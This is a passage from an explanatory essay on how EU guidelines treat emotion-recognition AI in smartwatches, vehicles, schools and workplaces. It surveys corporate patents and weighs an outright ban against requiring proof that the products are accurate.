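| Attention headband in a school | Banned whatever its accuracy | No federal ban and no required accuracy test |

How the law treats a privately bought smartwatch depends on how its maker describes it. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 class smartwatch AI that detects feelings from data such as heart rate as high-risk. A maker that claims to measure only bodily arousal might avoid that category, and its claim would be closer to what the evidence supports. That claim would be harder to defend if the app encouraged the wearer to interpret the score as anxiety.

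The law is less clear for an employer that gives out the same watch but never sees the scores. The guidelines allow call centre staff to use emotion recognition for their own training if human resources staff don't see the results and the results don't affect the trainees' jobs. A watch whose data only the employee can see resembles that case. But under the guidelines, general well-being doesn't count as a medical reason, so an employer would be wise to get legal advice before making the watch part of a stress programme.

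A drowsiness alarm is legal because fatigue is a physical state, which makes the alarm one of the few systems to pass the test described earlier. But the exemption depends on what the system infers. If a haulage firm updated a cab camera to detect anger as well as closing eyes, the anger detector would come under the ban unless it met the safety exception. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* mentions that such systems are already meant to recognise signs of aggressive driving.

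The school headband is the clearest example of a banned use in the guidelines, which specifically prohibit schools from inferring pupils' interest and attention. The Act's own support for this prohibition is less clear, since attention isn't an emotion in ordinary language. The guidelines allow schools to track students' eyes during online exams to catch cheating, as long as the software doesn't also infer anxiety. A headband maker could argue that its device also measures only where a pupil's attention is directed, although a headband, unlike an eye tracker, can't show what the pupil is looking at.

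### Patents and products at work

Employers and technology companies are still interested in reading workers' moods, but much of the evidence for this is patents. In August 2026 The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon for tracking emotions through voice, and Nvidia for inferring emotions from audio. Meta had patented a wearable that would analyse its wearer's emotions from recordings of their voice and surroundings. Most patents never become products, as the article notes. A patent also doesn't show who would see the results. One Microsoft patent application would let users keep negative emotions out of their on-screen animations, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft may use emotion detection for richer work meetings*.

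WeWork, the office-rental company, had a prototype that judged moods from faces, but it gave high scores even to uncomfortable smiles and was never widely adopted. Imentiv AI, a start-up in California, offers to read job candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. Using such a system in recruitment would be illegal in the EU.

The Irish Times also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that nearly two-thirds of large US companies monitor employees. The estimate includes tracking locations, logging keystrokes and taking screenshots, so it doesn't show how many companies try to detect emotions, or how many use wristbands to do so. The article's examples mostly involve faces and voices. Employers that already record keystrokes or calls could add emotion scores without giving anyone a new device, so scoring emotions from those records may be a more immediate concern than skin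 sensors.

### Whether to ban or require proof

The argument for a ban begins with how hard it is to challenge a score. An employee can dispute a record of lateness with a train ticket, but has no comparable way to prove that they were calm at 3 p.m. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, studied patent applications and concluded that failures of emotion recognition can be invisible and affect high-stakes decisions. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* describes research interviews with 14 US job seekers who had been through job interviews that used emotion AI. Some worried about losing a job because the software's standard for smiling was higher for women. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but validation studies should check for it.

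Supporters of a ban also object to accurate systems. A wristband that always detected when an employee was angry with their manager would give the manager more power, and the employee less privacy, than one that was often wrong. Consent doesn't solve this if employees could lose a promotion by refusing. A ban is also simpler to enforce than a requirement for evidence, because inspectors don't have to judge whether a validation study was sound. Many inspectors would probably struggle to do so, given the inflated accuracies in published research.

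People who would allow validated uses can reply that the EU's ban is partly arbitrary. It covers stress detectors however well they perform, but not systems that infer fatigue from heart signals, which have predicted drowsiness poorly in new drivers. If a watch could warn exhausted doctors months before they burned out, forbidding hospitals from using it might also harm both doctors and patients. Managers already judge their employees' moods by eye, with no published error rate, so a tested sensor might be fairer.

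The last point is a good reason to compare sensors with managers, but a manager doesn't watch employees all day or record impressions as numbers. The stronger argument is that sensors might help doctors, but employers don't need to see anyone's score for that. A doctor could wear the watch and keep the data, as participants did in the burnout trial. Jeffrey Stanton, a professor of information studies interviewed by The Irish Times, likewise thinks that cameras tracking expressions could be useful if employers didn't use them for "negative feedback".

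For decisions about individuals, a strict requirement to prove that a product works would currently exclude many of the same products as a ban, because few stress scores have been tested on the people and decisions they are used for. If the sensors became much better, the proof requirement would let employers use them, while a ban would not. The EU would then have to decide whether it objects mainly to unreliable readings or to employers reading emotions at all.
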